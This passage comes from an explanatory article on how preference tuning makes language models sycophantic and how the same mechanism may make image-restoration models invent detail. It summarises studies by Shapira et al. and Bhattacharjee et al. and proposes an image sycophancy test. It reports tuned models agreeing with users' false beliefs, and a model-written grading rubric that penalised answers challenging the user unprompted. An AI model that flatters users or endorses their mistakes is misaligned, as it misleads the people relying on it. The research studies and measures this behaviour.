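The same thing can happen in restoration when a quality term outweighs a fidelity term. With Wu and colleagues' smaller model, for example, users preferred the tuned outputs even though some full-reference scores had worsened. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update included several changes. Unlike the experiments on restoration rewards, the OpenAI case therefore does not isolate the effect of the user ratings.

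### When preference tuning increases agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023) linked sycophancy to preference data, finding that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a preference makes a tuned model more sycophantic.

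They consider questions in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with that belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the optimum of the KL-penalized reward, the change in the probability of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

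When the reward tends to give the untuned model's agreeing answers more weight than its corrections, the covariance is positive and tuning increases agreement. The change is small if the untuned model almost always corrects the user, because it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce.

When tuning is weak, so that $\beta$ is large, the direction depends only on the mean gap,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=0],$$

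which is the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. Under stronger tuning, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while corrections earn 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0, and the untuned model agrees half the time. The average correction earns only 0.5, so the mean gap favours agreement. With $\beta = 10$, agreement rises slightly, to 51%. With $\beta = 1$, the rare excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 15%.

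The mean gap depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, not only on how often agreement wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% each win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but under the Bradley-Terry model its average reward is about 0.09 below that for correction, so weak tuning would reduce agreement.

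The covariance formula holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, whether the output is text or an image. Replacing $A$ with $h$, the amount of hallucinated content in a restored image, turns the left side into $\delta$ for one degraded input. In the blurred-skin example, tuning reduced errors because plain skin had the higher reward and was more often correct, which made the covariance between reward and error negative.

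A developer could estimate this covariance before tuning, using outputs from the untuned model and the true originals, but the estimate would not guarantee the result of tuning. In Algarni and Ju's experiment, the Aesthetic reward was almost unrelated to faithfulness among the candidates, yet tuning on it still made the outputs less faithful. Shapira and colleagues also note that real training only approximates the optimum their formula describes.

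### A penalty for agreement

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0\big]}\right\}.$$

If agreement is always rewarded exactly 1 more than correction, $\lambda$ is 1 and the penalty cancels the advantage. Among models no more sycophantic than the untuned one, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary tuned model. It does not remove sycophancy from before tuning.

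They derived this penalty without testing it, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user's belief is false. An equivalent penalty for restoration would need a hallucination detector, which can be fully reliable only when the true original is available.

### How often reward models favour agreement

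Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice by adding a user's mistaken guess to factual questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

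The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from another model produced more agreement on those questions as $N$ grew, and less on the rest. A model tuned with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The prediction about direction therefore held, but these reward models scored correction higher on most questions. Part of the measured gap may also come from style. The researchers used different instructions to get the two sets of answers and did not control for length or sentiment, and a reward model may give higher scores to an encouraging tone.

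### Agreement that the user deserves

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged the user's claim as well as the answer in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers: HH-RLHF, from paid crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries. An automated grader scored each answer's agreement with the user from 0 to 6. Its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched human labels on 92% and 93% of examples in two checks.

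In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
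| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often occurs where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits Community Alignment best. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for invalid moral or personal claims than for valid facts, so voters there rewarded agreement in some cases where a chatbot should push back.

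The results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, who looked only at questions where the user was mistaken and found that the reward favoured agreement on a minority of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the three datasets, so they did not measure how far tuning would amplify these gaps. They also warn that if users in a dataset are mostly right, a reward model may learn from even appropriate choices that agreement is good in general.

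Sharpness could mislead an image reward model in the same way. When Su and colleagues' raters preferred the original photographs, they were favoring real detail. A reward model trained on such choices might learn to reward any fine detail, including invented detail when no original is present.

In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO and an AI judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Another model wrote the grading instructions, and its instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position, although nobody had asked it to include this penalty. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the instructions for these 20 values and 36.9% with instructions that favoured the opposite values. The gap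 had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it, so the experiment demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

### Where the comparison with sycophancy holds

Sycophancy in language models and false detail in restored images can both arise when raters reward outputs they cannot verify. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception will rate the wrong answer higher. Similarly, a rater who has never seen the original photograph may reward a sharp, well-formed digit without knowing whether it is correct. In both cases, raters report their preferences honestly but lack the fact they would need to catch the error.

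Anyone with the degraded input can check a restored image against it, but false content that fits the input is often harder to check than a false statement in text. A reader can look up the claim that muscle turns into fat, but there may be no other record of a licence plate in a blurred photo.

The larger difference is that sycophancy depends on what a particular user believes. Shapira and colleagues exclude mistakes that a model would make without any sign of the user's opinion. Most restoration models receive only a degraded image, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who submit the same frame to the same model cannot tell it what they hope to see. If tuning has made the model favour plain skin or crisp edges, its output reflects the general taste of its raters, which is closer to flattery than to agreement, as in the altered portrait of Alex Pretti.

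Requests to a chatbot to "enhance" a picture more closely resemble sycophancy, because the wording can convey what the user believes. Someone who asks for a clearer view of the gun in a man's hand has already said that there is a gun. Extra information about the user or the subject may add to the pressure to agree. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 language models, with increases from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A reference photograph of a suspect might have a similar effect, although their experiment used only text.

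The usual test for sycophancy, which compares a neutral question with one that includes the user's mistaken belief, would also work for images. Researchers could take blurred frames of a man known to be holding a phone and ask a model, before and after preference tuning, either to sharpen the picture or to sharpen the gun in his hand. If tuning made guns more common under both requests, it would have increased hallucination in general. If it widened the difference in how often guns appeared under the two requests, it would have made the model more sycophantic.
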